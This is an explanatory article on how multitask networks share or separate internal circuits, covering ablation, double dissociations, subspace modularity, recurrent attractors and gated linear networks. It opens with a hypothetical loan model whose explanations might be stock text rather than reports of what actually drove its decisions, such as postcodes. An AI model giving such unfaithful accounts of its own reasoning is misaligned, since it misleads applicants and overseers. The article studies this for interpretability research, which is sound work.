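# Shared and separate circuits in networks trained on several tasks, and what they mean for models that explain themselves

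## What it means for two tasks to share a circuit

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training nudges the weights, step by step, so as to lower a loss, which is a single number measuring how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. In multitask training one network learns several tasks at once. The simplest recipe adds up the losses:

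$$L(\theta)=\lambda_A L_A(\theta)+\lambda_B L_B(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of weights, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses on tasks A and B, and the positive numbers $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ set how much each task counts. Since there is only one $\theta$, both tasks use the same weights.

Suppose a bank trains a language model to decide loan applications and to state which facts decided each case. Such a statement is a self-explanation, the model's own account of what caused its answer. Both the decisions and the explanations improve during training. The same mechanism might produce both, or each might have its own.

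A network that decides loan applications and explains its decisions might use one circuit for both tasks. In that case, a quantity inside the network tracks, say, the applicant's debt relative to income, and it both determines the decision and is read out in the explanation. The explanation is then a grounded report, meaning that it depends causally on the internal state it describes. Alternatively, the network might use two circuits, one that makes the decision and another that has learned from the training examples what explanations of loan decisions tend to say. These stock explanations tend to mention debt and income, and they will score well because debt and income usually do determine the decision. As long as the two arrangements produce the same words, the loss is the same for both. If further training makes the decisions depend on the applicant's postcode, however, a grounded explanation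 starts to mention postcodes, while the stock explanation still mentions debt.

### Why common weights settle nothing

One set of weights might seem to imply one mechanism. It does not. Take two unrelated networks, one for each task, and set them side by side. Each layer of the combined network has the weight matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}W_A & 0\\ 0 & W_B\end{pmatrix}$$

with zeros wherever a connection would run from one half to the other. This is now a single network with a single $\theta$, and anyone can train it on the summed loss. But changing $W_A$ has no effect on $L_B$, so the part of the training signal that comes from task B never touches $W_A$. Joint training here amounts to two separate trainings that happen to run on the same day.

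The summed loss allows an ordinary network, one that starts with connections everywhere, to drift towards such an arrangement. It also allows the opposite arrangement, a single hidden layer that computes what both tasks need, with a thin output stage for each. Either can bring the loss close to zero. We can't test whether two computations are separate by looking for zeros among the weights, because they can be separate even when every neuron takes part in both. A two-neuron example below shows how.

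### Circuits and the ways to interfere with them

A neuron, or unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function, and passes on the result, called its activation. A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes information. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally by treating the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. A circuit is then a subgraph that contains at least one path from inputs to outputs. For language models, researchers usually work with coarser nodes. These are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons that process each position separately.

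The formal definition admits many useless subgraphs, so researchers need a criterion for picking out the useful ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual criterion, which is that a circuit is faithful if the model's behaviour on the task survives the removal of everything outside the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and they deliberately make this definition depend on the method. A researcher who draws the graph, selects edges or measures faithfulness differently will get a different circuit.

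Two tasks share a circuit when both depend on the same mechanism, so that disrupting it affects both. They have separate circuits when an experimenter can disrupt either task alone, even if the mechanisms for both lie in the same layers or neurons. Whether two tasks appear to share a circuit therefore depends a lot on how the experimenter disrupts them.

The crudest test is ablation, which means removing part of the network and seeing which tasks it then does worse on. Zero ablation sets the chosen activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average, and resampling ablation gives them the values they take on some other input. The choice of method can reverse the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, put ten two-option questions about capital cities to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and zeroed 12 selected neurons. The margin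 between the right and the wrong option fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the 12 neurons matter to the task. But when Yavuz gave the same neurons their values from other capital questions, the margin barely moved, because their activations were nearly constant from one question to the next. The model depended on a steady signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal was specific to any particular capital.

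Activation patching is the more precise tool. The experimenter runs the model on an ordinary prompt and on an altered one, storing the activations, then repeats one of the runs with a single component's activation copied from the other. The component was necessary if putting its altered value into the ordinary run makes the answer wrong, and sufficient if putting its ordinary value into the altered run restores the answer. Yavuz also used patching, on a question about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" but which requires the model to first work out that the main character is Simba. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", Qwen3-1.7B answered "Simba". In 9 of 11 chains of this type, the patched model began its answer with the intermediate name. Patching random neurons never had that effect.

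A single ablation can still be misread. If removing some neurons severely impairs task A and leaves task B intact, those neurons may be specific to A, or A may just be the harder task, which any damage of that size would impair first. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries. They address it by looking for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs A but not B and another impairs B but not A, because a difference in difficulty cannot produce both results.

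### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

Researchers in both neuroscience and machine learning usually lesion individual neurons, and call a network modular if different tasks use different neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this approach has produced false negatives, because a computation can have separable parts even if no neuron specialises.

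Their method starts from the vector $h$ of all the activations in a layer and applies a matrix $Q$ to it. The transformed vector falls into blocks,

$$Qh=[\,z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

with $z_A$ for task A, $z_B$ for task B, and a residual $z_{\text{res}}$ for everything else. To ablate task A's block, one applies $Q$, sets $z_A$ to zero, and applies $Q^{-1}$ to return to ordinary neurons. How much separation the method can find depends on what kind of matrix $Q$ may be:

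- *Unit-level modularity*: $Q$ may only reorder the neurons. The two tasks then occupy disjoint sets of neurons.
- *Orthogonal modularity*: $Q$ may rotate the activity, which preserves all lengths and angles. The tasks then occupy perpendicular subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions in the network's activity, and it may cut across many neurons.
- *Linear modularity*: $Q$ may be any invertible matrix, within a bound on its condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretching to its least. The subspaces need not be perpendicular.

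The levels are nested, so a network that separates two tasks by neurons also separates them at the looser levels. The strictest level at which separation succeeds gives some information about how the computations are arranged in the network's activity.

Two neurons are enough to see the difference. Let task A need a quantity $a$ and task B a quantity $b$, and let the neurons have activations

$$h_1=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}.$$

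The output stage recovers $a$ as $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ for task A and $b$ as $(h_2-h_1)/\sqrt2$ for task B. If $a=4$ and $b=2$, zeroing the first neuron changes the outputs to 3 and 3, and zeroing the second changes them to 1 and −1. Both outputs are wrong in each case, so a neuron-by-neuron lesion study would find one fully shared circuit. Rotating the hidden space by 45 degrees, however, gives new coordinates that are exactly $a$ and $b$. Setting the first of these to zero and rotating back gives outputs of 0 and 2, which removes task A's quantity and leaves task B's output correct. Zeroing the other coordinate does the reverse, so the tasks show a perfect double dissociation even though no neuron specialises in either one.

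Rotation fails if, for example, $h_1=a+b$ and $h_2=b$. Changing $a$ then moves the activity in a direction 45 degrees from the direction in which changing $b$ moves it, and no rotation can make the two perpendicular. An invertible map can, since $a=h_1-h_2$ and $b=h_2$. Some invertible map can separate any two directions that differ at all, but if they are nearly parallel, the map has to magnify a tiny difference enormously, and success means little. This is why Saha and colleagues bound the condition number.

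Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. The first example above puts two features in two dimensions, so it has no superposition, even though both neurons are mixed. Adding a third independent feature to the same two neurons would create superposition, because no invertible map can give three directions in a plane an axis each. In distributed coding, many neurons carry one feature. Saha and colleagues point out that a dense rotation can spread two computations over every neuron in a layer and leave them as independent as they were. Superposition and distributed coding both describe how features are arranged in the activity, whereas a double dissociation concerns what stops working when part of the network is removed.

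### Networks trained on cognitive tasks

To put a number on separation, Saha and colleagues define a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI}=\max\{0,\;\min(s_A,s_B)-\max(c_A,c_B)\}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the drops in accuracy on each task when the ablation targets that task, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the collateral drops on the task the experimenter meant to spare. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops, so a score near 1 requires each ablation to remove nearly all accuracy on its target task and almost none on the other.

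They applied it first to a well-known task from neuroscience. A recurrent network, whose activity at each moment feeds into its activity at the next, receives noisy motion and colour signals together with a cue that tells it which of the two to report. Ten such networks, with 256 units each, gave these average accuracies under a linear split:

| Ablation | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
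| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Ablating a task's own part lowers performance by an average of 36.4 points for motion and 31.4 for colour, while lowering the other task by at most 3.6 points on average. These averages give an index of about 0.28. Splitting the same networks by neuron or by rotation gave an index close to zero. Ablating the residual (bottom row) lowers both tasks by about 15 points, as expected if both use it, so even here motion and colour are partly separate and partly shared.

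The same networks show that a signal can be easy to read from a direction in the activity even when the network's behaviour hardly depends on that direction. For each signal, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicts it. The motion direction accounted for 77% of the variance in the motion signal, and the colour direction did about as well for colour. Yet deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

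The more contested case involves networks that learn many tasks. In 2019 neuroscientists introduced a suite of short cognitive tasks in order to ask how one recurrent network could hold a range of skills. Saha and colleagues trained new 256-unit networks on 11 such tasks, mixing them at random throughout training, and the networks exceeded 95% accuracy on every one. Some networks used softplus units, whose output is never negative and can grow without limit, and others used tanh units, whose output flattens out at −1 and 1. For a pair of tasks they then scored each unit by its fractional task variance,

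$$\text{FTV}_i=\frac{\text{Var}_A(h_i)-\text{Var}_B(h_i)}{\text{Var}_A(h_i)+\text{Var}_B(h_i)},$$

which is 1 for a unit that varies only during task A, −1 for one that varies only during task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. The pair was Anti, in which the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and DM1, in which it must report the stronger of two stimuli. In softplus networks 74% of units scored beyond 0.5 in one direction or the other. In tanh networks only 30% did. The 2019 work had found the same contrast, and on Saha and colleagues' telling its authors took it to mean that tanh networks lack modular structure.

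Ablation gives a different picture:

| How the split may be made | Softplus, DDI | Tanh, DDI |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

By neuron, the tanh networks show nothing. An optimised search for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raises the score only to 0.08, so poor sorting is not the explanation. Rotation brings it to 0.37 and a general linear map to 0.47. (In the softplus column the linear map scores slightly *below* rotation, although every rotation is a linear map. Each score records the best split the optimiser happened to find, and a better one may exist.)

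Anti and DM1 have no computational requirements in common under the 2019 classification that Saha and colleagues adopt, so if any two tasks in the set separate, these should. The procedure also optimised for separation. It started from the ranking of units by task variance, trained $Q$ so that one simple readout could perform Anti from $z_A$ alone and another could perform DM1 from $z_B$ alone, and every 100 rounds kept the version that scored best on a stand-in for the final index. The final test used fresh trials, but a high score still shows only that a separating split exists, not that the network is organised along it.

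A flexible enough map might separate any pair of tasks, but Saha and colleagues have decent evidence that theirs do not. In the motion-and-colour networks, the fitted maps scored 0.261 on average, while random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009 and maps fitted to shuffled targets scored 0.010. The method also failed to separate pairs of cognitive tasks that ought to overlap. DM1 against a version with a delay between the stimuli reached at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks, over every linear setting they tried. DM1 against a version with a context cue reached 0.048 and 0.002, respectively.

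A shared circuit would produce low scores like these, but so would an unsuccessful search. It may also be unrealistic to expect a double dissociation with the delayed version. That task contains all of DM1 plus a memory requirement, so a lesion that breaks DM1's comparison should also break the delayed comparison.

Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in vision models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. Here they measured which images or sentences lie close together in each subspace. This shows what the subspace encodes, but they leave testing its effect on behaviour to later work. That test matters because the motion and colour directions had little effect on behaviour, so encoding something doesn't show that a network uses it. The causal result has so far been shown only in small recurrent networks.

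### Several circuits for one behaviour

A task may have many circuits, although all of this assumes it has one. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every subgraph. They found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and for each of these an average of 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings significantly, but the trend levelled off after about four gates.

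Larger models behave similarly to these toy models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard test in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any connection from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each scored 100% in isolation. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both circuits, which is close to what chance would give. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

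Two circuits for the same task can overlap by only 4%, so low overlap between circuits for different tasks is not strong evidence that the tasks use separate machinery. High overlap is not strong evidence of sharing either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for different tasks in language models consist largely of the same MLP blocks.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one task but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models of the Pythia family, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. Circuits for rare and common words looked different. But in the largest model, two circuits extracted from words of the *same* frequency shared only 38.5% of their connections, compared with 36.6% for words of different frequency. Connections selected for one frequency band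 also helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. They call this result phantom specialization, meaning that the extracted circuits differ but perform the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected a difference in those six.

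Chen and colleagues describe many mechanisms for one task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues describe one mechanism with many circuits. The disagreement is partly about terminology. The evidence somewhat favors the one-mechanism reading, because Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activity between conditions and found it interchangeable, whereas Chen and colleagues compared structure and accuracy. But the swap experiment covers a narrow copying task, and it doesn't rule out differences inside a single component.

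Méloux and colleagues allow that a circuit may not need to be unique, provided the explanation predicts what the network will do and lets someone control it. Researchers can likewise test for sharing without finding a unique circuit for loan decisions. They can change some internal activity and watch whether the decision and the stated reason change together. The result applies to that intervention at that level of description, so two experimenters can get different answers without either being wrong. In the tanh networks, an experimenter who can only switch off neurons cannot disrupt Anti without also disrupting DM1, but one who can first rotate the neurons' activity can separate the two tasks.

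## Recurrent networks trained on pairs of memory tasks

Ablation can show that two tasks share circuits in a trained network, but it can't show how training produced the sharing. *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (Turner and Barak, 2023) followed small networks through training on tasks that required them to remember recent inputs. The networks used shared circuits for two tasks unless the loss ruled it out, except that networks that began with separate circuits kept them.

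### Memory as a state that activity settles into

In Turner and Barak's recurrent networks, which had 100 tanh units, the activations $h_t$ at one moment help to set those at the next:

$$h_{t+1}=\tanh(W_{\text{rec}}h_t+W_{\text{in}}u_t+b_{\text{rec}}),\qquad y_t=W_{\text{out}}h_t+b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $u_t$ is the external input and $y_t$ is the output. When there is no input, only the recurrent weights $W_{\text{rec}}$ and a constant act on the activity, so anything the network remembers must persist as they are applied repeatedly.

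A single neuron can hold a memory if its connection to itself is strong enough. Let its activity follow $h_{t+1}=\tanh(wh_t)$, where $w$ is the weight of that connection, and suppose an input has left the activity at 0.1. With $w=0.5$, the activity runs 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and soon vanishes. With $w=2$, it runs 0.10, 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and settles near 0.96, where it stays. If the input had left it at −0.1, it would have settled near −0.96, so the neuron stores one bit, the sign of the last input.

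The states at 0.96 and −0.96 are attractors: activity that starts nearby settles into them. Zero is also a resting state, but with $w=2$ it is unstable, because any small push away from it grows. In a larger network, activity near zero may grow along some directions and shrink along others. Each direction of growth corresponds to an eigenvalue of $W_{\text{rec}}$ with a magnitude above 1, where the eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches activity along that direction. Turner and Barak counted these unstable directions to measure how complicated a network's dynamics had become.

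An attractor can be larger than a single point. A line attractor is a continuous line of resting states and can store a quantity such as brightness. A limit cycle is a loop that the activity follows indefinitely, and it can drive a rhythm.

### Separate channels and three training regimes

In every task, the network received brief pulses of varying strength separated by silent gaps, and its output was scored in training only during the gaps. Holding whichever of two possible pulse values came last requires two fixed points, while holding any value within a range requires a line attractor. Reporting the sum of the last two pulses requires a plane attractor. The fourth task, oscillating around the last value, requires limit cycles.

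Turner and Barak gave each task its own input channel and its own output channel. If two tasks shared an output but had different targets for the same pulse, their internal states would have to differ, and separate attractors would result from the wiring alone. With separate outputs, the tasks can use the same internal states or different ones, so any overlap comes from training. For the same reason, all tasks had the same input and output statistics, and no extra input marked the current task. A constant cue of that kind would change the rule by which the activity evolves, in effect giving each task its own dynamical system.

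What remains is how to score the idle task. Write $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the two outputs and $y_A^*$ and $y_B^*$ for their targets:

| Regime | What a trial contains | Squared error on a trial of task A |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | One task; training ignores the idle output | $(y_A-y_A^*)^2$ |
| Orthogonal | One task; the idle output must be zero | $(y_A-y_A^*)^2+y_B^2$ |
| Parallel | Both tasks, with pulses at random times | $(y_A-y_A^*)^2+(y_B-y_B^*)^2$ |

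The gated regime constrains the network least. A network could hold the last pulse in one attractor and send its value to both outputs, whichever task the pulse belonged to, and training would never penalise the value on the wrong output. The same network fails in the orthogonal regime, because output B has a value when it should be zero.

### Sharing by default

Turner and Barak trained 30 networks on each pair of tasks in the gated and orthogonal regimes. In gated networks, the attractors for two tasks overlapped completely if both tasks needed the same kind of attractor. Even a limit cycle and a set of fixed points occupied similar regions of the activity space. In nearly all the gated networks, a linear classifier failed to find a flat boundary with one task's activity on each side. In the orthogonal regime, the attractors occupied separate regions and the classifier succeeded.

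The orthogonal half of this contrast is not very informative. All the targets in these pairs were positive, so a network that solves the orthogonal regime has $y_A-y_B$ above zero when task A runs and below zero when task B runs. Both outputs are linear readouts of the activity, so this difference already gives the flat boundary between the tasks. The gated result is the informative one, because separate attractors would have solved the gated tasks just as well, yet almost no network developed them.

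The number of unstable directions supports the same conclusion. Turner and Barak trained networks on between two and six fixed-point tasks at once. In the orthogonal and parallel regimes, the number of unstable directions grew in proportion to the number of tasks. Some growth is unavoidable there, since six outputs that vary independently need at least six dimensions of activity. Gated networks developed a single unstable direction however many tasks they learned. The pattern also held in GRU networks, a recurrent design with learned switches that control when the memory updates. These switches are unrelated to the gated regime.

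Turner and Barak inferred a shared circuit from where their networks' activity goes. They did not lesion the networks to see which tasks failed. Still, if a network has only one unstable direction, flattening it would probably disrupt the memory for both tasks.

### How the first attractor captures the second task

The proposed explanation depends on the order in which attractors form. Early in training, the recurrent weights are weak and zero activity is the only resting state, so the memory of a pulse fades during the gap in both tasks. Training on the resulting errors strengthens the recurrent weights until zero becomes unstable along one direction and a pair of attractors appears. From then on, the recurrent weights carry the activity from a pulse in either channel to one of these two attractors, so where it ends up depends mostly on the attractors and only slightly on the channel.

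Both tasks can now use the stored value. If adjusting the output weights reduces both losses enough, the error signal fades and no longer drives the network to form another attractor. If one loss stays high, as it must in the orthogonal regime, training continues until a second direction becomes unstable. If the loss can still be reduced this way, the new attractor tends to form near the old one. Gradient descent changes each recurrent weight in proportion to the activity passing through it, so it mainly reshapes the dynamics in regions that the activity already visits.

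To check this account, Turner and Barak trained networks whose recurrent weights had the form $W_{\text{rec}}=mn^{\top}$, with two columns in each of $m$ and $n$. Two numbers then describe the dynamics completely, so every attractor can be plotted in a plane. In the parallel regime, with two fixed-point tasks, a pair of stable states appeared when one eigenvalue passed 1. Another pair appeared when the second eigenvalue later passed 1, which left four stable states, one for each combination of the two stored bits. Each drop in the loss coincided with one of these crossings. In the gated regime, a single crossing solved both tasks. These observations cover only three networks, one per regime, but they agree with the counts from the larger sets. Turner and Barak add that reuse speeds up learning, an advantage that the theory of gated linear networks makes precise.

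Tasks on a shared attractor need not use the same part of it. In a further experiment, six tasks each required the network to output a different function $\phi$ of the last pulse $v$, among them $v$, $v^2$, $v^4$ and $(1-v)^4$. All six used one line attractor. How far apart two tasks lay on it depended less on how much their outputs differed than on how much their steepness differed:

$$d(\phi_1,\phi_2)=\int\big(|\phi_1'(v)|-|\phi_2'(v)|\big)^2\,dv$$

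The functions $v^4$ and $1-v^4$ give nearly opposite answers, but this distance between them is zero because they are equally steep at every point. A linear output stage can turn one into the other by flipping the sign and adding a constant, so both tasks can use identical internal states. Opposite-looking behaviour is therefore poor evidence that two tasks use separate circuits. A linear output stage cannot turn $v^4$ into $(1-v)^4$, because the two functions are steep in different places.

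### Networks that begin with separate attractors

Turner and Barak tested whether gated networks share attractors because the task requires it. They took networks that had solved the orthogonal regime, and so had separate attractors, and continued training them in the gated regime with added noise. The attractors stayed separate, even though nothing in the loss now favoured keeping them apart.

This happens because the gated loss is the orthogonal loss without the $y_B^2$ term, as the table of losses shows, so a network that has already formed two attractors in the orthogonal regime starts gated training with almost no error left to correct. One attractor or two can bring the gated loss close to zero, and the loss does not favor either one. A network that starts from weak weights reaches the shared solution first and stops there. Sharing is therefore a bias that comes from the path training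 takes, which is why Turner and Barak call it a simplicity bias rather than a hard constraint.

Without the added noise, this result would be almost trivial, because gradient descent barely moves a network whose loss is near zero. But Turner and Barak describe the test in only two sentences and don't give the size of the noise or the length of the retraining. Later work from the same laboratory suggests that both could matter. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) added noise to the training targets of a simple linear network. Features of its connections that had no effect on behaviour drifted steadily, while the behaviour stayed the same. The test by Turner and Barak shows that separation can outlast the loss that produced it, but it doesn't show how long the separation lasts. Longer or noisier retraining, or a penalty on large weights, might eventually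 merge the separate attractors.

Ger and Barak also simulated ten pairs of identical nonlinear networks. They trained one network in each pair on a memory task and the other on an integration task, then trained both on the same third task. A classifier could still identify which task each network had learned first, using only features of the connections that did not affect its current output. Since these features don't affect behaviour, the finding doesn't replicate the attractor result. In their linear networks, though, hidden differences of this type made networks with the same current behaviour respond differently to further training.

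Even the reliance on attractors is a bias of ordinary training. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. All 40 developed the same line attractors. They then trained further networks with a penalty on activity that could be used to linearly predict an earlier network's activity. These networks also solved the task, but they kept the running total in oscillating activity and did not directly use fixed points to store it.

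The scale of a network's starting weights affects which tasks come to have similar activity. In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained 20 GRU networks on four tasks, which required responding towards or away from a stimulus, with the stimulus either visible or remembered. In all 20, the tasks' activity came to align by response direction rather than by the need for memory. The researchers could predict this alignment from the first steps of training by measuring how closely the change that one task's errors caused in a second task's activity matched the change needed to reduce the second task's own errors. When they varied the scale of the starting weights from 0 to 10, this grouping appeared consistently below 6. Above 6, the tasks aligned more overall, but less predictably.

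### Partial sharing across fifteen tasks

Tasks with several steps can have only some steps in common. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on 15 tasks adapted from the 2019 cognitive suite. All tasks used the same stimulus inputs and outputs, and a separate rule input marked the current task. They use "dynamical motif" to mean the pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that carries out one step of a computation, such as storing an angle.

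In the simplest case, the network learned two tasks. In MemoryPro it receives a direction, waits, and responds in that direction; in MemoryAnti it responds in the opposite one. While the stimulus was on, the step where the tasks conflict, activity for the two tasks moved toward different stable points. After that, both tasks required the network to remember the direction of the coming response, and it used the same ring attractor (a line attractor closed into a circle) for both.

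Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks used the same fixed point by blending one task's rule input into the other's in steps of 5% and tracking the fixed point. They counted it as shared if it moved smoothly and kept its stability. Two categorisation tasks met this criterion, but the fixed point jumped between DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response away from the stimulus, and ReactPro, which requires an immediate response towards it. They acknowledge that a jump is weaker evidence of separate fixed points than a smooth path is of a shared one, because another way of blending the inputs might have avoided the jump.

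Lesions supported the division into motifs. In a network whose units could only take positive values, silencing one cluster of units harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another cluster impaired tasks that require a response away from the stimulus, but left the fixed points for tasks that require a response toward it nearly unchanged. Networks with tanh units seemed to have similar clusters that did not line up with individual neurons, which Saha and colleagues later confirmed by ablating subspaces.

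The motifs also transferred to a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on DelayAnti and MemoryPro, froze all the weights, and trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as fast as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not been trained to respond away from a stimulus learned it much more slowly or failed. Since the recurrent weights could not change, the difference in speed is good evidence that MemoryAnti reused motifs learned from the earlier tasks.

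A shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing, because networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still reused motifs. This fits Turner and Barak's account, but the two papers differ on modularity. Turner and Barak take a modular representation as a sign of some constraint, whereas Driscoll and colleagues found modules without any penalty meant to produce them. However, Driscoll and colleagues' design contains a different kind of constraint. All 15 tasks use the same output, and some require opposite responses to the same stimulus, so the network's activity must differ between those tasks at some point. The shared channels may also have encouraged some of the overlap, an ambiguity that Turner and Barak removed by using separate channels. Partial sharing is not unique to artificial networks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt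 and colleagues (2025) found that monkeys switching between three related tasks reused the same subspaces of neural activity.

### What does not carry over to large models

Turner and Barak describe their own tasks and architectures as "very far from state of the art", and their networks differ from language models in more than size. In their account, the first attractor captures the second task because the network repeatedly applies the same weights to its activity. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, passes the activity for each piece of text through a stack of different layers once. Nothing makes that activity settle, so these experiments don't explain why language models would share circuits by default, if they do.

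Language models also differ from Turner and Barak's networks in their channels, since they read every task through one input stream and answer through one vocabulary. The prompt remains available throughout, much like the constant cue that Turner and Barak left out because it gives each task its own dynamics. Their networks share by default because of a design that language models don't have.

The training regime offers a closer parallel. If a bank scores its loan model on decisions in some examples and on explanations in others, the loss has no term that penalises overlap between the two, as was also true in the gated regime. But gated networks shared circuits only when they started from weak weights, and a pretrained language model starts with circuits for many tasks, possibly including one for judging loans and another for writing plausible reasons. In 100-unit networks, separate circuits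 persisted after the loss stopped requiring them. Whether they would persist in the loan model is unknown, and finding out would require examining the model before anyone trains it to explain its decisions.

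## Gated linear networks and why shared pathways learn first

Turner and Barak noted that reusing an attractor speeds up learning. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) derived a similar advantage for networks without attractors. In their theory, weights that serve several tasks receive more training signal than weights that serve one, so the shared weights grow sooner and leave little error for the rest of the network to correct. The theory covers networks that pass activity through a stack of layers once, as language models do, so it could apply where the attractor account does not. However, it rests on several assumptions, some of which fail when a trained model gets a new objective.

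### A linear network with switches

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear function at its neurons. Its output is the input multiplied by one matrix after another, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. But it learns differently from a single matrix, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other layers.

Saxe and colleagues add gates, which are switches that turn layers or connections on and off for particular inputs. The activity of layer $v$ is

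$$h_v=g_v\sum_{q}g_q W_q h_{s(q)}$$

where the sum runs over the connections $q$ that lead into the layer, $W_q$ is the weight matrix of a connection, $h_{s(q)}$ is the activity of the layer it comes from, and $g_v$ and $g_q$ are the gates. For any one input, the open gates leave an ordinary linear network. Different inputs can open different gates, so the whole network can compute nonlinear functions such as XOR. The experimenter sets the gates for every input in advance, and training changes only the weights.

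The main example is a routing task. An input arrives in one of $M$ input domains, each with its own bank of neurons, and the network must respond in one of $M$ output domains. Every route from an input domain to an output domain requires the same mapping, which in the simulations links four items to seven properties each. Training pairs each input domain with only $K$ of the output domains, so it covers $KM$ of the $M^2$ routes (28 of 49 when $M=7$ and $K=4$) and leaves the others for testing.

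Each input domain has its own first layer of weights and each output domain has its own last layer. All routes pass through a single hidden matrix in between.

### Counting the paths through a weight

Under the theory's assumptions, the mapping splits into independent strands, each of which learns like a network with one neuron per layer. For one strand, let $a_i$ be the weight from input domain $i$, $b$ the hidden weight, and $c_j$ the weight to output domain $j$. The route from $i$ to $j$ then multiplies its input by $c_jba_i$. Let $s$ be the correlation between the input and the correct output, and $d$ the variance of the input. The error signal on the route is

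$$E_{ij}=s-c_jba_id$$

which reaches zero when the route gives the best possible answer. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to a sum over all the trained routes that pass through it. Each route contributes its error signal multiplied by the other weights along the way:

$$\tau\frac{db}{dt}=\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{\text{all }KM\text{ routes}}c_ja_iE_{ij},\qquad \tau\frac{da_i}{dt}=\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{K\text{ routes from }i}c_jb\,E_{ij}$$

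The constant $\tau$ sets the time scale, and the factor $1/KM$ appears because each route makes up that fraction of the training data. The sum for the hidden weight has $KM$ terms, while the sum for an input weight has only $K$. If all the input and output weights start at about the same small size, one number $a$ can stand for all of them, and the equations reduce to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{1}{M}\,ab\,(s-a^2bd),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a^2(s-a^2bd)$$

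When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the hidden weight $b$ grows $M$ times as fast as $a$. The final ratio between them is smaller than $M$ because each weight's growth also depends on the size of the other. Multiplying the first equation by $2Ma$ and the second by $2b$ makes their right-hand sides identical, so $Ma^2-b^2$ stays constant during training. If the weights start small, this quantity stays close to zero, and $b$ ends up close to $\sqrt{M}$ times $a$. With seven domains, the predicted ratio is about 2.6, and the simulated networks matched it well. The number of trained outputs, $K$, cancels out of this ratio.

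### A race between shared and private paths

A network could also solve the routing task without sharing anything, by giving every route a path of its own. Saxe and colleagues let $P$ be the number of routes that run through each hidden matrix, from 1 with no sharing to $M^2$ with full sharing. When training covers every route, the equations become

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,ab\,(s-a^2bd),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,a^2(s-a^2bd)$$

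With ten domains on each side, a private path is open for only one input in a hundred, and the factors in front of both equations are 1/100, compared with 1/10 and 1 under full sharing. If one network contains both types of path, the shared path should win this "neural race" by reducing the error first. The error multiplies every gradient, so the private paths then stop growing. The equations describe networks in which every path shares to the same degree, so Saxe and colleagues infer the outcome of the race from how fast separate networks learn.

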